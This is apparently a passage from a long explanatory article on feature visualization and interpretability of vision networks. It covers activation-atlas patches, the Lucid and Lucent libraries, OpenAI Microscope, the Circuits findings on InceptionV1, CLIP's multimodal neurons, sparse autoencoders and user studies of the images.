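In a larger test, they pasted sets of ten patches into 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two out of five photographs, and in about half when they could choose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come from covering part of the object. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* gives a success rate of 45% for noodles and up to 93% for other patches.

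This is much stronger evidence than the 2015 dumbbell images, because the pictures led to a prediction about real photographs that often came true. It doesn't confirm every detail of the explanation. The noise patch controls for the effect of covering the whale, but showing that the stitching matters would require a ball without stitching. The suspicion that ImageNet has more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans also remained unconfirmed, though counting the photographs would have settled it.

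The results also do not show how common such errors are. Carter and colleagues selected the comparisons by hand, tested only InceptionV1, and found that some comparisons revealed no effective patch. Patches optimized by computer to fool a network work far more reliably. An atlas also includes only what the sampled photographs contain, and atlases are hard to compare across layers or networks because similar features appear in different places in each one.

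### Lucid and Lucent today

Lucid is no longer under active development, and its owners have archived the code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to 6 February 2023. According to Lucid's guide, the library is research code that volunteers maintain, and it doesn't support TensorFlow 2, the newer version of the Google software it runs on. In 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 398 downloads of Lucid in a month and a latest release more than four years old.

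Lim Swee Kiat adapted Lucid for PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow, under the name Lucent. Lucent is not affiliated with the Lucid team. piwheels' *torch-lucent* page lists nine releases between May 2020 and May 2021. Ecosyste.ms' *Lucent* page records a code change as late as March 2025, but the library's guide still called it "pre-alpha". According to Lucent's documentation, Tom Lieberum developed the library further and wrote the documentation, parts of which are unfinished.

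Lucent keeps Lucid's division into objectives, parametrizations and transformations, and works with any PyTorch image network. Lucent's parametrizations include the image generator from DGN-AM, so a user can compare pictures of the same unit with and without a learned prior. By default, Lucent rotates images by up to 10 degrees and scales them by up to 10%, twice as much as in the 2017 article, but shifts them less. It also stops after 512 steps instead of the article's 2,560. Two pictures of the same unit can therefore differ because of the settings alone.

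## The OpenAI Microscope website and what became of it

Lucid could make an image of any unit, but users had to run code and wait even if they only wanted to look one up. In April 2020 OpenAI launched Microscope, a public website of precomputed images. It covered every significant layer and neuron of a few widely studied vision networks, and each unit had its own web address.

### What the site contained

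OpenAI's announcement gives the number of networks as eight in its first sentence and nine near the end, without explaining the difference, and press reports repeat one figure or the other. VentureBeat named AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet v2 among the networks and said the collection held millions of images. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) also mentions a version of AlexNet for Places, a dataset of scenes. It quotes the site's statement that the networks had hundreds of thousands of neurons in total and many quirks that made the work harder than expected.

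According to InfoQ, visitors chose a "location", the part of the network to look at, and a "technique", the kind of picture to see there. In an example from KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020), the visitor opens AlexNet, picks the layer conv5_1 from a diagram of the network, and sees pictures of the layer's units. The visitor then chooses a unit to see its optimized images and dataset examples.

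The site also had DeepDream images and synthetic tuning curves, according to Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020). Most techniques worked at only one level of detail. For instance, an optimized image could show a single unit but not the layer it belonged to.

A synthetic tuning curve plots a unit's activation across a family of artificial test patterns. The method is close to what Hubel and Wiesel did with slits of light, and it likewise covers only the patterns somebody thought to try. For example, a program could draw the same line at 36 angles, five degrees apart, and record the activation for each. One narrow peak would mean that the unit responds mainly to lines near one orientation, and a flat curve would mean that orientation makes no difference. An optimized image shows only the top of such a peak, while the curve also shows how quickly the response falls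 away from it.

Dataset examples show only which images activate the finished unit, though KDnuggets describes them as the training images that were relevant to a feature's formation. To find out whether particular images shaped the unit, researchers would have to retrain the network without them, as Le and colleagues did with faces.

### Three reasons for building it

The first reason OpenAI gives is that Microscope cut the time needed to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds. At one minute per image, the 528 channels of InceptionV1's mixed4d layer would take almost nine hours, long enough to discourage browsing. OpenAI's researchers considered the quick lookup essential to their discovery of high-low frequency detectors, units that respond where fine detail on one side meets coarse detail on the other. This is the developers' own experience, and it doesn't show how much outside researchers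 gained.

The second reason is that links make claims easier to check. OpenAI's example is the claim that unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 is a car detector built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. "4c" stands for the layer mixed4c, and 447 is the channel's number. With links to all three units, a reader can see within a minute whether the pictures of 4b:373 show wheels. But "built from" is a claim about the weights between the two layers, and the pictures could look right even if the car detector received little input from the other two units. Checking that part of the claim requires examining the weights or changing the units' activations.

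Links also show which network a claim is about. OpenAI mentions five versions of InceptionV1 in circulation. If two of them come from separate training runs, channel 447 in one has no particular relation to channel 447 in the other, so a reader who loads the wrong version may reject a correct claim.

The third reason is that visualizing whole networks systematically can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, and OpenAI wanted to keep the field open to people without that equipment. VentureBeat reported that others could reuse the images under a Creative Commons licence.

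OpenAI compared its short list of networks to the few "model organisms" that biologists study in detail. It described the site's main value as "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing networks over a long period. The image generators' poor results on ResNet-50 had shown that such comparisons need care. Long-term comparison also depended on OpenAI keeping the pages online.

### The addition of CLIP

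OpenAI planned to add more models and techniques in the months after the launch. The only addition on record came in March 2021, when OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* announced pages for every neuron in a version of CLIP, a network that learned to match images from the internet with the text around them. This version, RN50x4, is a ResNet-50 scaled up four times. Besides optimized images and dataset examples, the new pages had text feature visualizations, which are made by searching for text, rather than an image, that excites a neuron.

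The accompanying article, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), relied on these pages. *Three times Distill*, an issue of the Dynamically Typed newsletter about the article, notes that the article's neurons for regions such as the USA and Europe had their own pages on Microscope. Some of the claims were serious enough that readers might want to check them, such as OpenAI's report that neuron 1895, which it called a "Middle East" neuron, had an association with terrorism.

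CLIP also exposed a limit of any catalogue with one page per neuron. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the network could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but they looked for a "San Francisco" neuron and didn't find one. They think the network stores this information as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form. If so, a visitor could look at every page on Microscope without finding it.

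### After March 2021

Microscope was still a familiar resource around October 2021, when *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a project for a course on AI safety, mentioned it as the obvious place to look at finished images. OpenAI does not appear to have announced or explained an end to the site, so the project has no firm closing date. Several changes in these years would have made it harder to continue, but there is no evidence that any of them led to the site's end.

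OpenAI's announcement of Microscope lists Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter as the main contributors, and Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah as further contributors. By March 2021, three of the six no longer gave OpenAI as their employer. The article by Goh and colleagues listed Carter at another company, Observable, and gave no affiliation for Schubert or Olah. The people who remained were still able to extend the site, since the CLIP pages appeared that same month.

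Research was also moving from vision to language models. Carter and Olah co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which splits a language model's activations into simpler features, and Goh co-wrote *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Joseph, Suresh and colleagues cite both papers in *Prisma* (2025) and write that work on vision models had fallen behind, partly for lack of tools.

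OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. About 1,000 explanations, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's measure of how well they accounted for a neuron's behaviour. OpenAI then turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* describes one with 16 million features and a new viewer that shows the documents where a feature is active. Gradient ascent doesn't transfer easily to text, because a computer can't change a word by a small amount the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter.

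Finally, the software was ageing. The guide to *Lucid*, the source of Microscope's images, explains how to switch Google's Colab notebooks back to TensorFlow 1, but Colab has since dropped that option. The sample code that KDnuggets printed in 2020 stops with an error on any newer version. This made new pages harder to produce, though it wouldn't have affected finished ones, because stored images don't need TensorFlow. Adding CLIP had already required moving Microscope to a different backend (the software underneath the site), which Goh and colleagues count among the project's difficult technical challenges.

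### What survives

Anyone can still remake much of the collection. Lucid's archived code remains public, and OpenAI released the weights of CLIP RN50x4. It also published code for reproducing some of the diagrams in the CLIP article. According to Ecosyste.ms, this code was last changed on 21 March 2021 and takes up 7.81 kilobytes, which is too small to include the images.

If an article's links to Microscope stop working, its references to units are still usable. A reference such as 4b:373 identifies a unit, and a reader who has the right version of InceptionV1 can generate a new picture of it. But the new picture may not match the one the writer saw, and making it takes the minutes or hours that Microscope was meant to save. Broken links would matter most for the articles on InceptionV1's circuits, which make many claims about individual units, and for the CLIP article.

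*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) shows how researchers now work without such a site. The study applies sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers and makes its own pictures with Lucent, using a slightly modified copy of the network. Its dataset examples are more informative than a list of the strongest ones. The researchers divided the range from zero to a feature's highest activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images at random from each. If a feature's highest activation is 20, they would look at images that give it 1 or 9 as well as those that give it 19. If only the images above 16 showed curves, the feature would look like a perfect curve detector in its top examples but much less like one in this sample.

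Youngjin Shin's playground, named *Feature Visualization* after the 2017 article, is a smaller public viewer for InceptionV1. It runs in a browser and shows more than 1,500 units. Visitors can choose pictures for a neuron, channel, layer, class output or a combination of these. The playground covers only part of the network, since the nine main blocks alone have 5,488 channels.

### Prisma and Neuronpedia

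Prisma is a software library that gives access to more than 75 vision and video transformers, which cut their input into patches and process the patches together. It also includes more than 80 pretrained sparse autoencoders, so it shares the results of heavy computation, as Microscope did. But users have to run Prisma themselves, and it has no page to link to for each feature. The tools Joseph and colleagues describe can find the images that most activate a feature and show how patches draw information from one another, but they do not include optimized images.

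A catalogue of the features in Prisma's autoencoders would also be much larger than a catalogue of neurons. The standard setup turns 768 activations into 49,152 possible features. For one version of CLIP, more than 500 of these are active in each patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token (a word or part of a word) in similar autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 Small.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that the size of the pieces may explain some of the difference. This version of CLIP divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens. Counting repeats, an image would then involve about 25,000 active features in total, and a full-length text between 12,000 and 76,000. These totals make the two kinds of model look more alike, but a person who wants to understand one patch still has 500 features to go through. Limiting the number of active features per patch to 64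 or 128 didn't solve the problem either, because some features still responded to several unrelated things.

In some layers, replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's version even lowered the model's error. Joseph and colleagues think the autoencoder may be removing noise, but they haven't established why the error fell.

Neuronpedia is closer to Microscope in form, but mainly covers language models. The website has a page for each feature, such as feature 21474 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, showing text that activates the feature and often an explanation written by another model. Visitors can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature. *Announcing Neuronpedia* calls this crucial, because the examples with the highest activations can mislead. The DeepVis toolbox had offered a similar test with a webcam, whereas Microscope's images were all computed in advance.

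Neuronpedia includes much larger models than Microscope ever did. Its *Fall update* lists Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Neuronpedia's code is open source, so other groups can run their own copies, and it invites them to contribute new functions to the main site. OpenAI recently worked with Neuronpedia on an interactive viewer for weight-sparse transformers, which are language models with most of their connections set to zero. The viewer shows what goes into and comes out of individual neurons.

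## What the images revealed about vision networks

Microscope and the earlier tools gave researchers pictures of thousands of units. The best-known conclusion from these pictures is that successive layers of InceptionV1 respond to edges, then textures, patterns, parts of objects and finally whole objects.

### From edges to objects

Units in the first layer respond mostly to edges and colour contrasts. In later layers, channel 143 of mixed4a responds to dog fur, some channels in mixed4b respond to wheels and windows, and one in mixed4c responds to cars. *Feature Visualization* presents this sequence as the way the network builds up its understanding of an image. Zeiler and Fergus had seen a similar order in their deconvnet projections of a different network.

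Receptive field size explains part of the sequence. A first-layer neuron receives only 7 by 7 pixels, so it can't respond to a whole car unless the car fits in that patch. But a neuron with a large receptive field isn't necessarily an object detector, because it could respond to a texture anywhere in that field.

*Feature Visualization* supports the sequence with a selection of optimized images but gives no count of how many units in each layer fit the description. The layers are also less clearly separated than the summary suggests. For example, mixed3b already contains detectors for object boundaries, alongside units that respond to simple arrangements of colour.

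A unit that detects an object is also hard to distinguish from one that detects something the object always has. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, give the example of unit 4b:409 (channel 409 of mixed4b). The photographs that activate it show dog heads, but it might be responding only to snouts, or to a kind of fur found on heads. Its optimized image contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which is evidence that it detects dog heads. However, some of these parts may be unnecessary for the response, like the arms in Google's dumbbell images. Researchers needed evidence other than images to settle such questions.

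### Reading the weights between units

A group based mainly at OpenAI published the Circuits articles in *Distill* in 2020 and 2021. In the opening article, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that most units, or combinations of units, respond to something a person can describe, and that this makes the weights between them readable too. They call a small group of units and the weights connecting them a circuit.

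Besides optimized images and dataset examples, the group studied units with artificial test images that they drew. They also rotated photographs to see when one unit stopped responding and another started. They worked out from the weights which earlier units feed into a unit and which later units use its output. In one case they wrote the weights by hand to see whether the result behaved like the original.

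Olah and colleagues treat an optimized image as causal evidence. They argue that everything in it is there because it made the unit respond more strongly. This is an advantage over photographs, but their claim is slightly overstated. With preconditioning, a gradient at one pixel also changes its neighbours, so some of what appears in an image comes from the method. Later tests on InceptionV1 also raised doubts about whether the network processes such images the way it processes photographs.

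The weights come from training and don't depend on the visualization method. For a 5 by 5 filter, the weights from one earlier channel form a 5 by 5 grid. When that channel responds near the top of the filter's window, a positive weight in the top row raises the activation and a negative weight lowers it.

In many of InceptionV1's branches, a 1 by 1 filter reduces the number of channels before a larger filter. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights and show the product as one grid. This ignores the ReLU in between, so the grids are approximate.

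### The car detector

OpenAI illustrates Microscope's links with an example from this work, the car detector 4c:447 and two of its inputs, the wheel detector 4b:373 and the window detector 4b:237. The diagram in *Zoom In* links to a third input, 4b:491, which must be the car body detector that Olah (2023) lists with the other two in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. The weights clearly depend on position, with windows counting as evidence for a car at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom.

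A reduced version with invented numbers shows what such weights compute. Suppose the grid has only a top and a bottom row, and the bias is −6:

| Input | Weight at top | Weight at bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Window detector | 2 | −1 |
| Wheel detector | −1 | 2 |

If the window detector outputs 3 at the top and the wheel detector outputs 3 at the bottom, the car unit's activation, after adding the bias and applying the ReLU, is

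max(0, 2 · 3 + 2 · 3 − 6) = 6

Windows alone give max(0, 6 − 6) = 0, and so do wheels alone. An upside-down car gives max(0, −3 − 3 − 6) = 0. So this unit responds to a picture containing both only if the windows are above the wheels.

The weights support the label "car detector" because they could have contradicted it. If the car in the optimized image were an accident of the optimization, we wouldn't expect the unit's large weights to connect it to wheel and window detectors, let alone in the positions where those parts appear on a car.

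But this interpretation depends on the labels of the three inputs, which come largely from pictures and photographs. Olah compares the pictures to variable names in a computer program. The name "wheel" makes the program easier to read, but the code, which here is the weights, determines what it does. Anyone who doubts a name can examine the weights one layer down, and continue back to the pixels, though Olah admits this is a lot of work.

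A large weight also matters little if the earlier unit is rarely active. Olah and colleagues give no figure for how much of the car unit's activation comes from these three inputs. They also don't report the most direct test, which is to switch the inputs off and see whether the unit stops responding to cars. The weights are still good evidence for how the detector works.

The group tried something close to that test on dog heads. InceptionV1 has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right. Over three layers, the units for each direction inhibit those for the other, and later units then respond to both. When the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right, according to Olah's slides. The slides give no error rates, but the network's output changed as expected from the detector's label.

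### Curve detectors

The Circuits group tested the curve detectors in mixed3b more thoroughly than any other units. These ten channels each respond to curves in a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) optimized images for these channels and got curves every time, even with a diversity term.

They then tested one unit, 3b:379, on photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. Strong activations are rare, since the unit is active for only 11% of the patches in the dataset, and usually only weakly.

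To account for this, the researchers weighted each patch by its activation, so one patch with an activation of 1,000 counted as much as a hundred patches with an activation of 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's output. The researchers blamed the rest on noisy images and labelling errors, because attribution pictures showed faint curves in many patches that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. They may be right, but this argument uses the network's own calculations to overrule the human labels. Having a second person label the same patches would have been a more independent check.

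Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem, since the researcher chooses the orientation and radius. Simple drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and changes in colour and brightness made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses than curves, but the responses grew as the angles became rounder. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve could also shift the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that no optimized image had shown.

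The weights explain how the units work. An early curve detector excites a later one of the same orientation through positive weights along a curved path, and curves in the opposite orientation inhibit it along the same path. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by building curve detectors without training. A short program set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, and the resulting detectors responded to drawn curves roughly as InceptionV1's did. This is the strongest evidence for any unit in the series, although a match on drawings doesn't guarantee a match on photographs.

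In the optimized images, short lines stick out from the curves at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. They revealed a preference that people might not have thought to test, and it still has no agreed explanation. *Curve Detectors* suggests that the lines might reflect the spokes of wheels or the marks on clocks, help detect fur, or merely be a convenient way for the network to build the detector.

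### High-low frequency detectors

The group was not very surprised to find curve detectors, since biologists had already found cells that detect curves. But it had not expected the fifteen channels of mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail or blur on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes how the group worked out what these channels do.

The optimized images all contained this contrast, even when the optimization included a diversity term. The photographs that activated the units most included a microphone's mesh and a hummingbird's head feathers against blurred backgrounds. The units also responded to an MP3 player's brushed metal next to its shiny screen, where texture changes within a single object. That photograph helped rule out the otherwise reasonable label of object-edge detectors.

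The researchers also drew patterns with a different frequency on each side, varying the direction of the change and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of directions, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

The weights showed that the detectors' strongest inputs from the layer below fall into two groups, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. All the detectors use the same two groups and differ only in how the groups are arranged in space. A detector for fine detail on the left has positive weights from the fine group on the left and the coarse group on the right, and negative weights from the coarse group on the left and the fine group on the right. To check the groups, the researchers showed the network uniform textures at many frequencies and angles. Angle had little effect on either group, and each responded to the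 frequencies expected from its label.

The next layer uses these detectors mainly to find boundaries between objects. Eight of the 20 mixed3b channels with the largest weights from these detectors help to detect boundaries. A blurred background is a useful clue that an object has ended, which may be why training produced these detectors. That explanation is a guess, but independent tests as well as images support the rest of the account.

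### Families that recur across networks

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors both form families, in which each unit responds to the same pattern at a different angle. Olah and colleagues suspect that similar families form in most vision networks, and imagine a "periodic table" of visual features. If each network learned different features, researchers might have to start again with every new one.

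In 2020 the group found both families in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet, but called the evidence anecdotal. They compared the networks largely by looking for units with similar pictures. Olah and colleagues point out that two units can respond to many of the same images even if one detects fur and the other detects the bodies of dogs.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet sit at almost the same relative depth, between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. The researchers also analysed the weights of AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a ResNet, and found that the detectors were built the same way, from a fine-texture group and a coarse-texture group. This is much better evidence than similar pictures, because the networks could have built the same detectors in another way.

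Most of these networks learned from ImageNet, so part of the similarity could come from the shared photographs. But the group also found possible high-low frequency detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes instead. All of this concerns simple features in early layers and provides little evidence about later ones. The poor transfer of fooling images between AlexNet and GoogLeNet suggests that networks also differ a great deal.

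### Units with several unrelated meanings

Many units don't fit a single label. The standard example of these polysemantic units is channel 55 of mixed4e, whose diverse images had already shown cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues describe it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether cats and cars shared some subtle property, such as a particular curve or shine, but the images contained distinct eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

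The car circuit suggests how such units arise. Mixed4c has a fairly pure car detector. Rather than forming another one in mixed4d, the weights spread the information about cars over several channels that seem to respond mainly to dogs, including 4d:417, 4d:277 and 4d:241. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves units, because a network can store more features than it has units as long as those features rarely appear together.

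A small invented example shows how this can work. Units A and B are in one layer, and two units in the next layer read from them:

| In the image | A | B | Later car unit: max(0, A + B − 1) | Later long-snout unit: max(0, A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with a long snout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog with a short snout | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both dogs at the same position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

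Two units carry three features, which the next layer can separate. The separation fails only when both dogs are in the same position, which hardly ever happens.

The example also shows why labelling each unit from its picture goes wrong. A long snout and a car activate A equally, so its optimized image could show either one. Someone who sees a snout and labels A a "dog detector" will misread its response to every car. More pictures might reveal the car, but not that the network identifies a car from A and B together.

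Polysemantic units also make the weights hard to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that one can't examine separately. If 4b:373 responded to both wheels and, say, owls' eyes, its weight to the car detector would be much weaker evidence about how the network detects cars.

In 2020 Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage of the early layers. These figures reflect the group's own judgement. Photographs and optimized images agree that some units are polysemantic, so this is well established. Superposition is a hypothesis about the cause. The weights of the car circuit support it, and researchers later produced it in small artificial models, where five features fit into two dimensions. Olah considers the evidence in large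 models only suggestive. He sees superposition as the main obstacle to this kind of research because it could hide behaviour that nobody has identified.

### Photographs, drawings and written names in CLIP

Units in CLIP respond to more abstract concepts than those in InceptionV1, probably because CLIP learned to match images with text instead of with 1,000 fixed classes. Goh and colleagues found that unit 483 of InceptionV1 responds to photographs of human faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. They found that unit 244 of one version of CLIP responds to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, comic drawings of the character and an image of the word "spider". In 2005, neuroscientists had reported similar cells in the human brain, including one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

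This finding doesn't depend on optimized images. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh first noticed the Spider-Man unit in dataset examples, according to the article's list of contributions, and anyone can test it with ordinary pictures. Optimization helped the researchers survey other units, but they had trouble making it work on the largest CLIP models and didn't know why.

The researchers examined a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer to estimate how common understandable units are. They judged 76% to be interpretable and another 18% to be polysemantic with recognizable parts, and could not explain the remaining 6%. The 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is 64% to 88%, which accounts for the small sample but not for errors of judgement. The judgements were based partly on the optimized images.

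Researchers labelled about 650 images that activated a unit responding to Donald Trump to different degrees. Among images that activated it above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% had to do with Trump. The unit also responded, though less strongly, to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. A single label such as "Donald Trump" would therefore describe the unit's strongest responses but not all of its weaker ones.

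Because CLIP responds to written words as well as to objects, people can fool it by putting text in an image. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. They called this a typographic attack and found that handwritten labels in ordinary photographs often worked too.

The misclassification was measured from CLIP's output, so it would stand even if every optimized image were misleading. But it alone doesn't show that units like the Spider-Man one are responsible, since a network could read text in some other way. The evidence for unit 1330 is more specific. OpenAI found that this unit responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and that adding dollar signs to an image of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The image contained no piggy bank and no words naming one,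 but the unit's behaviour predicts this error.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curve detectors

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers a way to look for features that no single unit represents. Liv Gorton, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to the five early layers that the Circuits group had catalogued. An autoencoder approximates the list x of a layer's activations at one position as

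x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where b is a constant, dᵢ is a direction (a fixed combination of units) and fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is. The autoencoder has more features than the layer has units, but a penalty keeps most of them at zero.

In the example with units A and B, suitable directions would be (1, 0) for long-snouted dogs, (0, 1) for short-snouted dogs and (1, 1) for cars. The activations (1, 1) could then mean either one car or one dog of each kind. Gorton's penalty multiplies each feature's activity by the length of its direction, so the penalty is about 1.41 for the car and 2 for the two dogs. The autoencoder therefore learns to represent these activations as a car, which is also the more likely explanation.

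The curve detectors were a good test because researchers already knew a lot about them. *Curve Detectors* describes the family as covering all orientations, but its plot has two large gaps and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues thought that "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, partly filled these gaps. Gorton found features that matched the known curve detectors and others that filled several of the gaps. The network was already detecting these missing curves with combinations of units, which a catalogue of single units could not include.

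Gorton confirmed the new detectors with the same kind of drawn curves as the 2020 study, so this result doesn't depend on optimized images. The evidence for the other new features is weaker. It consists of pictures, along with photographs at different levels of activation. These features include several for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges that channel 44 of the second convolutional layer contributes to. The Circuits group had been unable to classify that channel.

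One of the double curve units, channel 359 of mixed3b, split mainly into a detector for each of its two curves and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the third feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. This supports Gorton's explanation, but it also shows that the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents examples without a systematic count.

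Gorton also found that Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one type of layer, and that this changed the network's behaviour significantly. Pictures made with the uncorrected copy therefore may not describe the units in the *Distill* articles.

### Which features belong to which branch

Each of InceptionV1's main blocks has parallel branches with filters of different sizes. The Circuits group had noticed that some branches specialize, with the curve detectors of mixed3b concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch. Gorton at first assumed that most features would stay within one branch, and trained autoencoders on single branches to save computation. Later autoencoders covering all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch. Curve detectors were among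 the most concentrated, so the main result holds, but the single-branch autoencoders must have missed other features.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the search to layers mixed4a to mixed4e. Its autoencoders cover whole layers and keep exactly the 32 most active features at each position instead of using the penalty. In the 5 by 5 branches, Bozoukov found features for complex shapes in mixed4a, for animals in particular poses or positions in mixed4b, and for particular kinds of dog in mixed4d and mixed4e. Colour features were concentrated in a 1 by 1 branch of mixed4d.

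The labels are based on optimized images and photographs, without drawn test images. Bozoukov notes that the optimized images for these layers are often too abstract to interpret without the photographs, although the two usually agree. The claim about branches is based on a separate measurement of what share of each feature's weight lies in a branch. For one animal feature in mixed4c, the 5 by 5 branch holds around 40% of the "total norm".

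The 40% share could indicate strong specialization or almost none, because Bozoukov doesn't specify how it is defined. The branch has 64 of the layer's 512 channels, or 12.5%. But if the share compares the lengths of the two weight vectors, a feature spread evenly over the whole layer would already score √(64/512), or about 35%.

Bozoukov also traced a small circuit by setting activations to zero in one layer and finding which activations in the next layer changed most. Features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b led to one for animals' faces in mixed4c, and then to features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The intervention doesn't depend on the pictures, but it covers only one example, and Bozoukov doesn't compare it with circuits that cross between branches. Such a comparison would show whether features tend to connect within branches of the same size.

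## Tests of whether the images help people, 2020 onwards

The researchers who labelled units in InceptionV1 and CLIP knew those networks well, and they decided for themselves whether a picture made sense. Starting in 2020, psychologists and computer scientists measured how well other people could use the same kind of picture. In most of these experiments, a participant sees images that strongly activate a unit and then answers a question with a known answer, such as which of two new photographs activates the unit more.

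### Agreement on what the images show

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues tested whether people see anything recognizable in the images at all. They used the generator from *Plug & Play Generative Networks* to make 100 images for each of 3,299 units in AlexNet. Five or six volunteers looked at each set of 100 and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, which.

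For the class outputs, 71% of the answers were "yes", and when people agreed on a name, it nearly always matched the class. For two hidden layers, conv5 and fc6, only 21% to 22% of the answers were "yes". At least 80% of viewers said "yes" for just 4.3% of the conv5 units and 3.1% of the fc6 units, far fewer than the DeepVis work had suggested. But Gale and colleagues had told participants to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that consistently detected dog fur might have failed their test.

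They also checked whether names such as "butterfly detector" fit the units. Of the 60 photographs that most activate unit 1199 of fc6, 59 show monarch butterflies. However, the dataset contains 1,241 monarchs that the network classifies correctly, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all. If the threshold is low enough to catch most of the monarchs, nearly all the photographs above it show something else. This is partly because only about one in 580 of the photographs shows a monarch, so a threshold that admitted just 10% of the others would let in about 72,000 of them. Still, a name that fits the images that activate a unit most can be a poor guide to how it responds to other images.

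### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared optimized images with dataset examples. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activate a channel of InceptionV1 strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The reference images were either photographs or images made with the method of the 2017 *Feature Visualization* article. The participant also saw two other photographs, from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, and picked the one they thought activated the channel strongly, a choice that guessing would get right 50% of the time.

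Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right in 82% of trials with optimized images and 92% with photographs, and did little better than chance without any reference images. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. If a person knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

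By this rough measure, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with optimized images and 84% with photographs.

The second experiment, with 23 people, produced a wider gap of 72% to 91% in the same set-up. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they scored about 64% with an optimized image and 73% with a photograph. People who had experience with convolutional networks did no better than people who had none. Choosing channels at random or hand-picking them for their clear images also made little difference, which eases the worry that published pictures are unrepresentative.

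Borowski and colleagues had included photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised by the result. Photographs might have an unfair advantage because the question is also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks behave on natural images. This is reasonable, but participants can also do well by simple matching. Suppose a unit responds to birds, and its dataset examples all show birds on branches. A participant who thinks it detects branches will usually still choose correctly, because the strongly activating photograph probably has a branch in it too.

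### Covering part of a photograph

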